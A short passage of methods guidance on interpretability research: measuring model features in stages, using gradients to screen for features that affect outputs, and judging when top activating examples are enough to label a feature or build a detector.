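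Researchers can avoid most of this work by measuring in stages. They can check the input side for every feature, use gradients to find those likely to affect the output of interest, and measure full response curves only for the few they intend to steer with or base a conclusion on. They can also reuse the same random directions for features in the same layer, as long as the prompts and push sizes match.

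Top examples are enough when a mistake would do little harm and someone will check the feature later, as when a researcher searches thousands of features for candidates to study. For a detector that reacts only to strong firings, the examples should be a random sample of all firings above its cut-off, since the top 20 may be unusual even among those. If the input-side check shows that a label fits as well at the weakest activations as at the strongest, a short list of top examples fairly summarizes when the feature fires, but not what steering it does.
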